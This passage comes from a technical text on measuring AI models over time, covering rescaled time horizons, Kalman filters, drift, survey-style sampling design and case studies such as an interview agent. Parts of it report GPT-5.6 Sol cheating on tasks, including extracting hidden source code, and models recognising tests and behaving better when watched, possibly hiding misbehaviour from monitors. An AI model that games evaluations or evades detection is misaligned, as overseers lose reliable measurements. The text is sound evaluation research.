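| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so no single conversion factor links the two scales. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same apart from a few missing from the new set. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, which are very wide. METR points out that those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites overlap heavily, so the change of scale can still cause a shift that stays within the intervals.

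Mixing the old and new scales can hide progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has only an old-scale estimate, 122 minutes, which is nearly the same as o3's new-scale estimate of 121 minutes. On the old scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 30% ahead of o3.

When an evaluation changes, the remedy is to run old models on the new version and change one thing at a time. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the old and new software gave nearly identical time horizons for the three models METR tried. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to noise between runs. It couldn't rerun every old model, partly because some were no longer available.

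The company can correct for these changes more easily if it keeps its data. If it changes judges, the new one can regrade all 2,400 stored answers, which puts the whole series on the new scale. If it changes the pool of requests, it needs the old snapshot, or at least a period in which it sends both pools to the same model. Sending 200 requests from each pool on one Monday would link the two scales with a standard error of about 3 points. That error affects every comparison across the switch, and readings from later Mondays don't reduce it.

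A change in analysis can also shift a model's scores without any new tests. METR fits a curve relating chance of success to task length for each model. Until 3 March 2026, the calculation penalized steep curves, which made the curves too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, March 2026). METR could recompute the figures from its stored results, so old and new models remained comparable.

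The same note tests other reasonable choices. For Claude Opus 4.6, different curves gave 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut its horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Even replacing its results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve.

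Errors in the task lengths cause a bias that the published intervals leave out and that running each model more often would not reduce. Only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured human times, and the rest rely on estimates. The longest listed times are probably too high, for the same reason that the highest reading among many contexts tends to be. Correcting for this might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

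A scoring rule can matter more than all of these. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

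| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure underestimates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three measurements robust, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

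For tracking progress, the usual rule seems the best of the three because METR applied it to earlier models. The measured horizon still depends partly on how well METR detects cheating, which it does with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers. A model that hid its cheating better would get a longer horizon.

### Models that recognise a test

Human labels can correct for a judge that misreads answers, but not for a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. GPT-5.2 recognised conventional tests almost every time.

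Suppose an agent misbehaves in 4% of sessions when it believes the work is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of the test sessions, the expected reading is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 4% = 1.3%. Adding sessions, judges or test dates would narrow the interval around 1.3%, not move it towards the 4% rate in real work. Pooling results across deployment settings doesn't help either if the agent recognises the tests in all of them.

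The bias can also change from one version to the next. If the previous version recognised only half of the tests and otherwise behaved identically, its reading would have been 2.5%. The company's measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by almost half after the update, while its users saw no change.

An evaluator can estimate the worst case by assuming that the agent never misbehaves when it recognises a test. All the observed misbehaviour then comes from the 10% of sessions in which it does not recognise one, so the rate in those sessions would be 1.3%/0.1 = 13%. At a recognition rate of 99%, a reading of 1.3% would put no limit on the true rate. The calculation assumes that the unrecognised sessions are otherwise typical and that the evaluator knows how often the agent recognises a test. The agent's written reasoning is only partial evidence of how often this happens, because the agent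 may recognise a test without mentioning it. Realistic tests, such as replays of real conversations, reduce the problem because they are harder to recognise.

METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. It still found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a conventional test before release can't settle whether this has happened, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

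## Estimating a level and a trend from a series of readings

Once the company has corrected for its judge's errors, it still has to estimate today's refusal rate from a series of Monday readings. Reporting only the latest reading is a poor method because the standard error stays at 2.1 points however long the company has been testing. Averaging all the readings is also a poor method. After 12 Mondays, the usual formula gives the average a standard error of 0.6 points, but the average describes the whole 12 weeks, and the rate may have changed since the first Monday.

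Suppose the true rate moves up or down by about one percentage point in a typical week, for no recorded reason. The average of 12 readings then typically misses today's rate by 2.0 points, hardly better than the latest reading alone. An average over a whole year misses it by 4.1 points, although the usual formula gives an error of 0.3 points. A better estimate gives readings less weight as they age.

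### A true value that takes a random step each week

The local-level model describes such a series with two equations:

reading = true value + noise

next week's true value = this week's true value + random step

The noise has variance R, which is 0.09/200 = 0.00045 for a Monday reading. The random steps average zero because the company has no reason to expect a rise rather than a fall. Their variance, q, is the drift rate, or the variance that unrecorded changes add to the true value each week. If a typical step is one percentage point, q = 0.01² = 0.0001.

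The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, keeps a running estimate of the true value and the variance of that estimate, P. Every Monday it goes through the same three steps:

- Predict. The estimate stays where it was, but its variance grows from P to P + q, because the true value may have moved during the week.
- Weigh. The weight on the new reading is K = (P + q)/(P + q + R). This is the rule for partial pooling again, with last week's estimate in place of the other contexts.
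- Update. The estimate moves the fraction K of the way towards the reading, and its variance falls to K × R.

After the first Monday, the variance P is 0.00045. By the second it has grown to 0.00055, so the new reading gets a weight of 0.00055/(0.00055 + 0.00045), or 55%. P then falls to 0.55 × 0.00045 = 0.00025, a standard error of 1.6 points. The table continues this calculation for five invented readings.

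| Monday | Reading | Weight on the reading | Estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 88.0% | 55% | 89.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 92.0% | 44% | 90.5% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 40% | 89.3% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 89.0% | 38% | 89.2% | 1.3 |

The weight soon settles at 37% and the standard error at 1.3 points. At that stage each week's drift adds as much variance as the new reading removes, which happens when

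P = (√(q² + 4qR) − q)/2 = 0.000168

The reading from a week earlier then has a weight of 23%, the one before it 15% and the one before that 9%. To get a standard error of 1.3 points from a single Monday's reading, the company would have to send about 540 requests.

The filter estimates today's value. To estimate the rate in a past week, the company can also use the readings from after that week, which is called smoothing. In the middle of a long series, smoothing reduces the standard error to 1.0 points.

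The company has to estimate q from the same readings, and 12 readings are too few to do it well. Their standard deviation of 2.5 points is close to the roughly 2.6 that a q of 0.0001 would produce, but it is also compatible with a constant rate.

Occasion variance can also look like drift. If each Monday's effect is independent of the others, it adds the same variance to the difference between any two Mondays' readings, whereas drift accumulates and adds more the further apart they are. Under the local-level model, the difference between readings d weeks apart has variance 2R + qd, which rises from 0.0010 at one week to 0.0020 at eleven. If the observed variance does not grow with d, the extra variance belongs in R, and the filter should put less weight on the newest reading.

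### How long an estimate stays useful

Suppose the company stops testing. Its estimate stays the same, but the true rate keeps moving, so after s weeks the variance of the estimate is P + qs. Let D be the smallest change that would matter to the company. Once the standard error has grown to D, the company can no longer tell from its old estimate whether such a change has happened. That occurs when P + qs = D², so

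useful life = (D² − P)/q

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, use this formula to calculate when a company's evidence about a deployed agent expires. If the company cares about changes of 3 points, its estimate lasts (0.0009 − 0.000168)/0.0001, or 7.3 weeks. The estimate lasts 23 weeks for changes of 5 points and 2.3 weeks for changes of 2 points. For changes of 1 point the result is negative, which means the estimate was too rough from the start.

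The definition is lenient, because at the end of those 7.3 weeks there is a 32% chance that the true rate is more than 3 points away from the estimate. To keep that chance below 5%, the company has to replace D with D/1.96, which shortens the useful life to about five days.

Larger batches extend the life only slightly. With 2,000 requests every Monday instead of 200, the estimate would last 8.7 weeks instead of 7.3. The drift rate matters far more. If the typical weekly step is half a point, the estimate lasts 32 weeks, and if it is two points, it lasts a week and a half. The drift rate is also what the company knows least about, so it should report a range for the useful life. (The best interval between batches depends on the drift rate too, as well as on cost.)

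### Straight lines and false trends

To check whether the assistant is getting worse, many people would fit a straight line to the readings and test its slope. With 12 weekly readings and independent noise, the slope has a standard error of 0.18 points per week. A fall of 0.35 points per week, or 3.8 points from the first Monday to the last, would be statistically significant.

The test assumes that the errors around the line are independent. Under the local-level model they aren't, because a random step in week 3 stays in every later reading. If the true rate wanders with a weekly step of one point and no preferred direction, the slope of a 12-week series has a standard deviation of 0.36 points, twice the calculated standard error. The test then gives a significant trend in 34% of such series instead of 5%. This rate rises with more data, reaching 80% for a year of weekly readings.

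The change would be real, since a wandering rate usually ends up higher or lower than it started. But the company would be wrong to conclude that the rate has a steady direction and will keep going that way.

Autocorrelation-robust standard errors correct for errors that resemble their neighbours in time. Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published the usual version in 1987. Let x be a week's distance from the middle of the series and e that week's distance from the fitted line. The variance of the slope is then

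SE² = (S₀ + 2w₁S₁ + 2w₂S₂ + … + 2w_L·S_L)/(Σx²)²

S₀ is the sum of (x·e)² over all weeks, and a calculation for independent errors would use only this term. S₁ is the sum of each week's x·e multiplied by the previous week's, S₂ is the same sum for weeks two apart, and so on up to a chosen lag L. The weights w fall steadily towards zero as the lag grows. This method treats neighbouring weeks as the clustered standard error treats questions about the same passage. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further week, the true variance of an average over many weeks is about three times what the calculation for independent errors gives, and the standard error is about 1.7 times as large.

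The correction works if the correlation fades within a few weeks and the series is much longer than that. Under steady drift the correlation never fades, and 12 readings are too few to estimate it. For a short series, the company is better off with the local-level model, whose assumption about drift is explicit.

### Steps

Models also change abruptly when a provider replaces a snapshot or an engineer rewrites the instructions. The table compares four ways of estimating today's refusal rate after 12 Mondays of readings. Each figure is the typical error in percentage points, and the filter uses the weights from the worked example throughout.

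| Method | Constant rate | Random weekly steps of 1 point | Steady fall of 0.5 points a week | One fall of 6 points, four readings ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Kalman filter | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| End of a fitted line | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The filter is never far from the best method under any of the histories. The line estimates today's rate equally well but can forecast badly. After the single fall of 6 points, the line keeps falling, and eight weeks later it is off by 5.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the filter. If the rate is falling steadily, the filter has the larger forecast error, 4.9 points compared with 2.5 for the line.

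The filter adjusts slowly after a jump, covering 37% of the distance to the new level in the first week, 61% after two weeks and 75% after three. During those weeks its stated standard error of 1.3 points is too small. If the company knows when a jump may have happened because it updated the assistant that day, it can add a very large variance in that week's predict step. The filter then gives the next reading nearly all the weight, which effectively restarts the estimate. Finding jumps at unknown dates requires alarms and tests.

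A single jump in scores can look like gradual drift. In Vasilyev's data, the average difference between Mistral's scores on two days grew steadily with the time between them, from 0.67 points at one day to about 1.0 at 25 days. Most of that growth came from the change of system on day 15 of 30. That change fell between the two days in only 1 of the 29 pairs one day apart, half of the pairs 10 days apart, and every pair at least 16 days apart. The jump was immediately visible in the daily averages.

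Fitting curves to a few points doesn't reliably distinguish a steady trend from a sudden jump. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how GPT-4.1 responded to people over four weeks of repeated conversations. In conversations about inner distress, the estimated probability that it would set a boundary, push back or refer the person elsewhere rose by 3.7 percentage points a week. The result held after the paper adjusted for changes in what people brought to the model. The paper tested for straight and curved trends and found only straight ones significant, which it takes as a sign that changes build up steadily. But with four points, a single jump between weeks 2 and 3 also produces a significant slope and exactly zero curvature. The paper resampled conversations within each week, so its intervals don't account for anything that affected a whole week.

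### Five months of graded job interviews

Zhang and Esposito applied the local-level model to an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment firm. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored each recording on nine aspects, such as delays and the handling of interruptions. Zhang and Esposito averaged the nine scores into an index and report changes in standard deviations (SD) of that index across recordings.

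Reviewer A worked on every batch, almost alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and scored about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 SD lower than A's. Differences between batches explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised the explained share to 16.2%.

When reviewers overlap, we can distinguish a strict reviewer from a worse agent. Within one batch, both reviewers grade the same agent in the same fortnight, so the gap between their averages measures their difference in severity, provided that neither gets the harder interviews. A reviewer who grades two batches measures the change between them on one scale. A regression with one term per batch and one per reviewer combines all these comparisons. If A had left on the day B arrived, no analysis could have distinguished B's severity from a decline in the agent.

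Between 9 May and 10 August, the raw average rose by 0.13 SD and the adjusted average by 0.48 SD. The arrival of a stricter reviewer, B, hid most of the improvement in the raw average. B graded 43% of the August batch, which lowered that batch's average by 0.34 SD (43% of 0.79). Over the whole period, the trend was 0.002 SD per month in the raw scores, 0.10 in the adjusted scores, and 0.12 in A's scores alone, which need no adjustment.

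Zhang and Esposito then smoothed the adjusted batch scores and found a rise of 0.53 SD (standard error 0.07) between the end of March and 10 August. The rate of critical failures, such as lost sound or a dropped call, instead rose from 2.8% to 6.3% in early May and then fell to 2.5%, so a straight line would have missed most of this change.

The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant. The gap between the two reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across batches, more than chance explains, although it had no trend. A harder problem is that A was almost the only reviewer before 21 May. If A's standards loosened over the months, that would look like an improvement in the agent. The firm could have tested this by mixing some March recordings into the August batch and having A grade them again, as with the anchors for a model judge.

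#### A useful life of five weeks

The drift rate in this study excludes the firm's three recorded updates, because the model includes an unconstrained jump in the agent's level at each of those dates. The typical unexplained movement was 0.086 SD per week, so q is 0.0074. For D, Zhang and Esposito used 0.20 SD, the change around the April update, which was the largest of the three. The variance of the last estimate was about 0.003, so the useful life is (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074, or five weeks. Across the 95% interval for the drift rate, the useful life ranges from 1 to 21 weeks. With D at 0.12 SD, the change around the late-July update, it would be a week and a half.

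Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the index moved in jumps. The largest was a rise of 0.34 SD between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded update. When the model also allows a jump of any size in late May, the estimated drift rate for the remaining weeks is zero, with an upper limit of 0.151 SD per week. The useful life could then be under two weeks or unlimited. Zhang and Esposito chose that jump after seeing the data, which biases the remaining estimate towards zero, but including it in the drift estimate treats a single event as steady weekly drift. The firm's experience is better described as one large unexplained jump in five months than as a useful life of five weeks.

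They offer three explanations for the jump. Somebody may have changed a setting outside the code repository, the model's vendor may have updated what it served under a fixed name, or the candidates may have changed (software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May). Differences between the reviewers probably explain a small part of the jump, about a quarter on the published figures. The gap between reviewers A and B was smallest in the 1 June batch, so subtracting the average gap makes that batch look better than it did on A's scale.

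The study also shows how much correlated readings can mislead a significance test. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches after the April update with the two before. The improvement has a p-value of 0.008 if every recording is treated as independent, but 0.29 if the test allows for anything that affected a whole batch during its fortnight. They therefore use these comparisons only to judge roughly how large the differences are.

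#### Support tickets as an outside check

The firm's support desk provided evidence that did not come from the reviewers. From 5 May to 17 September, candidates filed about 46 interview-related tickets a day, and users filed about 312 tickets a day on other technical problems. Zhang and Esposito fitted a line to the logarithm of the ratio of interview tickets to other tickets, using standard errors robust to autocorrelation over seven days. The ratio fell by about 10% a month (t = −2.69, where values beyond about ±2 are significant). Interview tickets per interview fell by 7% a month.

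The agreement is encouraging but weak. The number of tickets per interview fell only because interviews roughly doubled while tickets rose slightly. If the series ends on 31 August, the decline in the ratio is 8% a month and no longer significant. Two series that both move steadily for four months will agree in direction half the time by chance, and many candidates who meet a fault never report it. Zhang and Esposito regard the tickets as evidence of direction only, which seems right. The ticket record also began on 4 May, after the April update, so it can't confirm the rise in critical failures that spring.

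### Long series from outside testers

Outside testers seldom know when a provider has changed something, and they usually can't find out later. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers cannot learn what a chatbot would have answered last year to a question that nobody asked at the time. They argue for continuous series of readings instead of single audits.

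Two readings reveal little about a trend. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first test question, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of the users presented as strongly liberal. The gap is too large to be sampling noise, but a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so we cannot tell from these data whether xAI changed Grok's behaviour once, with a new release, or gradually.

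*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) contains the series closest to the company's. Its system, AI Watchman, regularly asks models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and records refusals. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion while the Texas legislature was debating the subject. Metaxa, who also worked on the paper, and Engler report that GPT-5's refusals were back to normal a week later.

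A short rise like that could be a brief change of policy or noise. The 3,121 passages fall into 52 categories, averaging about 60 each. At a refusal rate of 2%, an average category has one or two refusals, so a few borderline passages can double its rate for a week. The testers would also notice the most striking change among the 52 categories. Metaxa and Engler call the results preliminary and say they can't prove the cause. Repeating the affected passages several times on the same day would show whether the refusals were consistent.

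Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) collected a much denser series for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. From 23 July to 12 November 2024, they sent more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost every day, which cost about $33,000 on top of free credits from two providers. They turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and measured its distance from the average of all that model's answers to the same question.

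The distances jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October jump has a known cause, a new snapshot of GPT-4o. The September changes were small but persistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from saying it was not possible to predict the vote accurately to apologising that it could not predict it. Several Claude and GPT models changed together on 3 September. Two companies rarely change their models on the same day, so the cause may be something the testers' own program did to every request, although Gemini 1.0 Pro did not change.

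Measuring each answer's distance from the average over the whole period works least well for detecting changes in mid-September, the middle of the series. If a model gave one answer for the first half of the period and another for the second half, both would be equally far from the average, and the chart would show no jump. Comparing every answer with those from the first week would avoid this.

Between the jumps, answers fluctuated even at temperature zero and without internet access. Cen and colleagues could not identify the source, though the effect of server load on rounding is a likely candidate. Answers from one day to the next were highly correlated and sometimes identical, so treating 100 days as 100 samples would have made the error bars artificially small. For charts of averages over the whole period, Cen and colleagues instead calculated the standard error across questions for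 each day and averaged those errors, so that adding days would not by itself shrink the error bars.

*Changing Tunes*, a 2026 paper, reports the longest of these series, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. Their answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. The shifts often coincided with new versions. If most of the movement happened at releases, the slope of a line fitted to the 36 weeks depends on how many releases fell in that period. That slope would be a poor forecast of how any one version's answers will change before the next version replaces it.

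## Deciding when to measure and how much each time

The company chose to run 200 requests every Monday without checking whether another schedule would work better. The same budget would cover 50 requests every other day, or one large evaluation a month. The best choice depends on what the company wants to know. Estimating a long-run average requires measuring on many occasions, so that good and bad days average out. If the company wants a current figure, it needs to take each new reading before the last one is out of date.

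Suppose each occasion has a fixed cost equal to that of ten requests, because somebody has to start the run, check the logs and regrade the anchors. All costs below are in units of one request, including its grading.

### The best batch size for a long-run average

Let C be the cost of holding an occasion and c the cost of one item. B occasions with n items each cost B(C + cn), and the variance of the overall average is (σ²(occasion) + σ²(within)/n)/B. Doubling the number of occasions doubles the cost and halves the variance, so the best n is the one that makes cost times variance smallest:

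(C + cn)(σ²(occasion) + σ²(within)/n) = C·σ²(occasion) + c·σ²(within) + n·c·σ²(occasion) + C·σ²(within)/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with n and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

n = √((C/c) × (σ²(within)/σ²(occasion)))

If the cost ratio is 10, the variance of single scores is 0.09, and the occasion variance is 0.0004 (a standard deviation of 2 points between days), the best batch size is √(10 × 0.09/0.0004), or about 47 requests. The table compares ways to spend a budget of up to 2,400 requests.

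| Occasions | Requests on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 47 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 200 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 590 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 2,390 | 2.09 |

The exact batch size matters little, since batches half or double the best size cost only about 7% more for the same standard error. This helps because the company has only a very rough estimate of its occasion variance. A company in doubt should choose smaller batches, because batches that are too large can raise the cost much more than batches that are too small. If the true standard deviation between days is only 0.5 points, batches of 47 cost 11% more than the best design. If it is 3.7 points, the top of the range consistent with the 12 Mondays, batches of 200 cost more than twice as much as the best design.

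The formula also assumes that the effects of different days are independent. Forty-two batches in 12 weeks would be two days apart, and some of the disturbances Vasilyev recorded in chatbots lasted about a week. If all batches in a week share one effect, the 42 batches contain only 12 different effects. The standard error is then 0.89 points, no better than with 11 weekly batches of 200.

Survey statisticians use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village, with the village in place of the date. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, applied it to a survey of 8,100 households in Laos. Adding a rural village cost $149 and adding a household cost $24, because interviewers stayed in each village for a month. For questions with a typical similarity between neighbours, the best number was eight or nine households per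 village. The survey used 15 for practical reasons, which lost only 2% to 6% of the efficiency on those questions but a quarter or more on questions where neighbours were most alike.

They warn that the answer is only a rough guide, because the costs and variances are uncertain and each question has its own best number. The company faces the same difficulty if it measures refusals and lies about tools in the same batch.

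### The best interval for a value that drifts

An estimate of today's rate gets worse every week, so the company has to weigh the cost of a new batch against the cost of relying on an old one. Zhang and Esposito derive the best interval from four quantities:

- h is the number of weeks between batches.
- K is the cost of one batch, here 10 + 200 = 210.
- q is the drift rate, here 0.0001 per week, a typical weekly step of one point.
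- A is the loss weight, the cost per week of acting on a wrong estimate, per unit of squared error. If a week spent with an estimate 3 points off costs the company as much as 100 requests, A is 100/0.03², or about 111,000.

A batch every h weeks costs K/h per week. Between batches the variance of the estimate grows by q each week, so on average it is qh/2 higher than just after a batch, which costs A·q·h/2 per week. The sum K/h + A·q·h/2 is smallest when the two parts are equal:

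h = √(2K/(A·q))

For the company this is √(420/11.1), or 6.1 weeks. Four times the drift rate, or four times the loss weight, would halve the interval.

The formula leaves out the variance that remains just after a batch, assuming it barely depends on h. That holds only if the sampling variance is small compared with the drift over one interval. The company's drift adds one squared point a week, or six over six weeks, which is similar to its sampling variance of 4.5 squared points. The full expression for the average variance is ½√((qh)² + 4qhR), where R is the sampling variance of a batch, and using it gives a best interval of 5.5 weeks. The approximation is good enough here because the total cost hardly changes between five and six weeks.

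The company can also change the size of its batches. The table adds each schedule's weekly spending to the weekly loss from its errors.

| Schedule | Spending per week | Typical error (points) | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 every week | 210 | 1.5 | 234 |
| 30 every week | 40 | 2.3 | 101 |
| 90 every three weeks | 33 | 2.4 | 96 |
| 200 every six weeks | 35 | 2.4 | 102 |
| 200 every 13 weeks | 16 | 3.2 | 128 |

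The middle three schedules are almost equally good, so the number of requests per week matters much more than how the company divides them. Its current schedule would be right only if an error of 3 points were as bad as using about 1,700 requests a week, instead of 100.

Few companies know their loss weight, but they can work out what loss weight would make their current schedule the best one. Zhang and Esposito could not calculate the best interval for micro1's interviewing agent because they did not know the full cost of a batch or the loss from failures. They report that reviewers' pay came to $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 per fortnightly batch. At that cost and their estimated drift rate, a fortnight is the best interval if a week with an estimate 0.20 standard deviations off costs the firm $9,000 to $10,000. With 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, that is 10 to 30 cents per interview.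 The firm's managers can judge whether that figure is plausible more easily than they can estimate a loss weight directly.

#### When saving up is better

The formula assumes that the loss keeps growing with the error. But the loss is sometimes capped, because the company can stop relying on the estimate and do something safe instead, such as sending every borderline request to a human. *Buying Data Over Time* (Immorlica, Kash and Lucier, 2021) studies this case, with a budget that the decision-maker can save from one round to the next.

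In their example, the drift per round and the noise in a sample both have variance 1, the budget is one sample per round, and the fallback has a fixed loss of 0.75. Taking one sample every round gives an average loss of 0.618. Taking two samples every other round, and using the fallback in between, gives 0.582. Two rounds without samples followed by two rounds with two samples each gives about 0.576. Steady sampling is only slightly better than the fallback in each round, so it is better to concentrate the samples in some rounds, where they clearly beat the fallback, and use the fallback in the others.

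When each occasion also has a fixed cost, they recommend collecting data only after the estimate has become worse than the fallback. The best schedule of this kind achieves at least half of the largest possible gain over never sampling. For a company without a fallback, saving up has no such advantage, so regular batches are the sensible default.

### Fixed, fresh and rotating questions

Sending the same 200 requests every Monday makes a change easier to see, and sending new ones gives a better estimate for the whole pool. A household survey handbook from the UN Statistics Division gives the variance of the change between two surveys as

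2σ²(1 − Fρ)

Here σ² is the variance of one survey's result, F is the share of the sample common to both surveys, and ρ is the correlation between a household's answers in the two surveys. ρ can be 0.8 or higher for households, and it is 0.70 for the company's requests.

A rotating panel replaces part of the sample at each measurement. The US labour survey, which produces the monthly unemployment rate, has used one since July 1953. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*, a household answers for four months, leaves for eight and returns for another four. Three-quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier. This overlap makes estimates of monthly and yearly changes more reliable.

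The table applies the idea to 12 Mondays of 200 requests, with one wording and a constant true rate.

| Requests replaced each week | Standard error of the change between two Mondays (points) | Standard error of the 12-week level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| A quarter | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Half | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Replacing a quarter of the requests removes almost half of the error in the level and adds only half a point to the error in the change. The company can reduce the error in the change by giving more weight to the requests that both Mondays share. With half of the requests replaced, this lowers the standard error of the change from 2.4 to 2.0 points. The US survey's estimator uses the overlap in a similar way, but McIllece (2022), in *Optimizing the Current Population Survey Composite Estimator*, notes that this introduces a persistent bias, because people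 answer differently depending on how often the survey has already interviewed them.

That effect can be large. The UN handbook reports that the unemployment rate among Americans answering for the first time is consistently about 7% higher (in relative terms) than the average over all eight interviews. Respondents may get bored, or learn that some answers lead to more questions.

Test items can become less useful when they are repeated. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026), a protocol for monitoring bias, names two risks: items may leak and become familiar to the system, and a good score may increasingly reflect adaptation to the test. The company could cause such adaptation by rewriting the assistant's instructions until the fixed requests pass. *GPF-LiveNews* prevents leakage by applying one prompting method to new events in each round, but a difference between two rounds may then come from the events.

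A rotating panel lets the company check for leakage, because retained and new requests go to the same model on the same day. If the model does better on the retained requests week after week, they have probably leaked. If the company replaces half the requests each week, the average gap between the two groups after 12 weeks would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, small enough to detect a leak that makes a difference of two or three points. The UN handbook recommends keeping the whole sample for a survey that will run only twice and replacing about half each time for one that will run more often. Replacing a quarter or a half each week seems right for the company, unless new requests are expensive to write.

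### Even spacing and the hour of the day

Even spacing keeps the estimate as fresh as possible on average. With one batch a week at regular times, the latest reading is half a week old on average. With the same number of batches at completely random times, it is a full week old on average, because random times leave long gaps. Choosing a random moment within each week is a good compromise, with an average age of 0.58 weeks.

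*Optimal Measurement Times for a Small Number of Measures* (2019) studies the best times to measure a random walk over a limited period with instruments of different precision. It finds that regular spacing is best when there are many measurements, but that irregular spacing can be substantially better when there are only a few. A company that can run only one large and one small evaluation per quarter might therefore do better not to space them six weeks apart.

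A regular schedule can hide a cycle. If an assistant's refusal rate is one point higher on Monday mornings than on average, readings taken only on Monday mornings will all be one point too high, and taking more of them will not reveal the error. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend taking readings at least once a day, and ideally every hour, with several repeats each time. Their series, with readings every three hours, could not show a cycle shorter than six hours, because detecting a cycle takes at least two readings per period.

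The evidence for strong cycles in hosted models is weak, so hourly testing would be a poor use of the budget, but varying the testing time costs nothing. If the company sends its 42 batches 52 hours apart, the series takes 13 weeks and each batch falls on a different hour of the week, with those hours spaced evenly at four-hour intervals. Daily and weekly cycles then average out almost completely.

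### Extra batches after an update

An announced update is the only time the company knows its estimate may have become useless. Zhang and Esposito suggest routinely running a batch of measurements after each recorded deployment.

The company can use the filter to decide how large that batch should be. Suppose updates typically raise or lower the refusal rate by 5 points. The standard error of the company's estimate then jumps from 1.3 to 5.2 points on the day of the update. The usual 200 requests would reduce it to 2.0 points, and about 500 would return it to 1.3. If the old snapshot is still available, the company can compare the two snapshots directly by sending both the same requests on the same day.

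The extra batch should cover every property that matters. After micro1's April update, critical failures became more common even though the average quality score rose. One batch may also come too early. Zhang and Esposito say the unexplained jump in late May could have been a delayed effect of the April update. A second extra batch a few weeks later would help settle such questions.

### Cheap checks that trigger an expensive evaluation

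Providers also change models without announcing it. Immorlica and colleagues find that when the true value jumps rarely instead of drifting, the best plan is to take a few samples regularly and many once a jump is evident. Krishnamurthy (2012), in *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making*, finds a similar rule for detecting when a system enters a particular state. The observer should look rarely while the evidence points away from that state and more often as the evidence shifts toward it.

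The regular check can cost far less than an evaluation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that requests a single token from a model and compares the average log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) with earlier ones. The test detects a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it only works on endpoints that return these probabilities.

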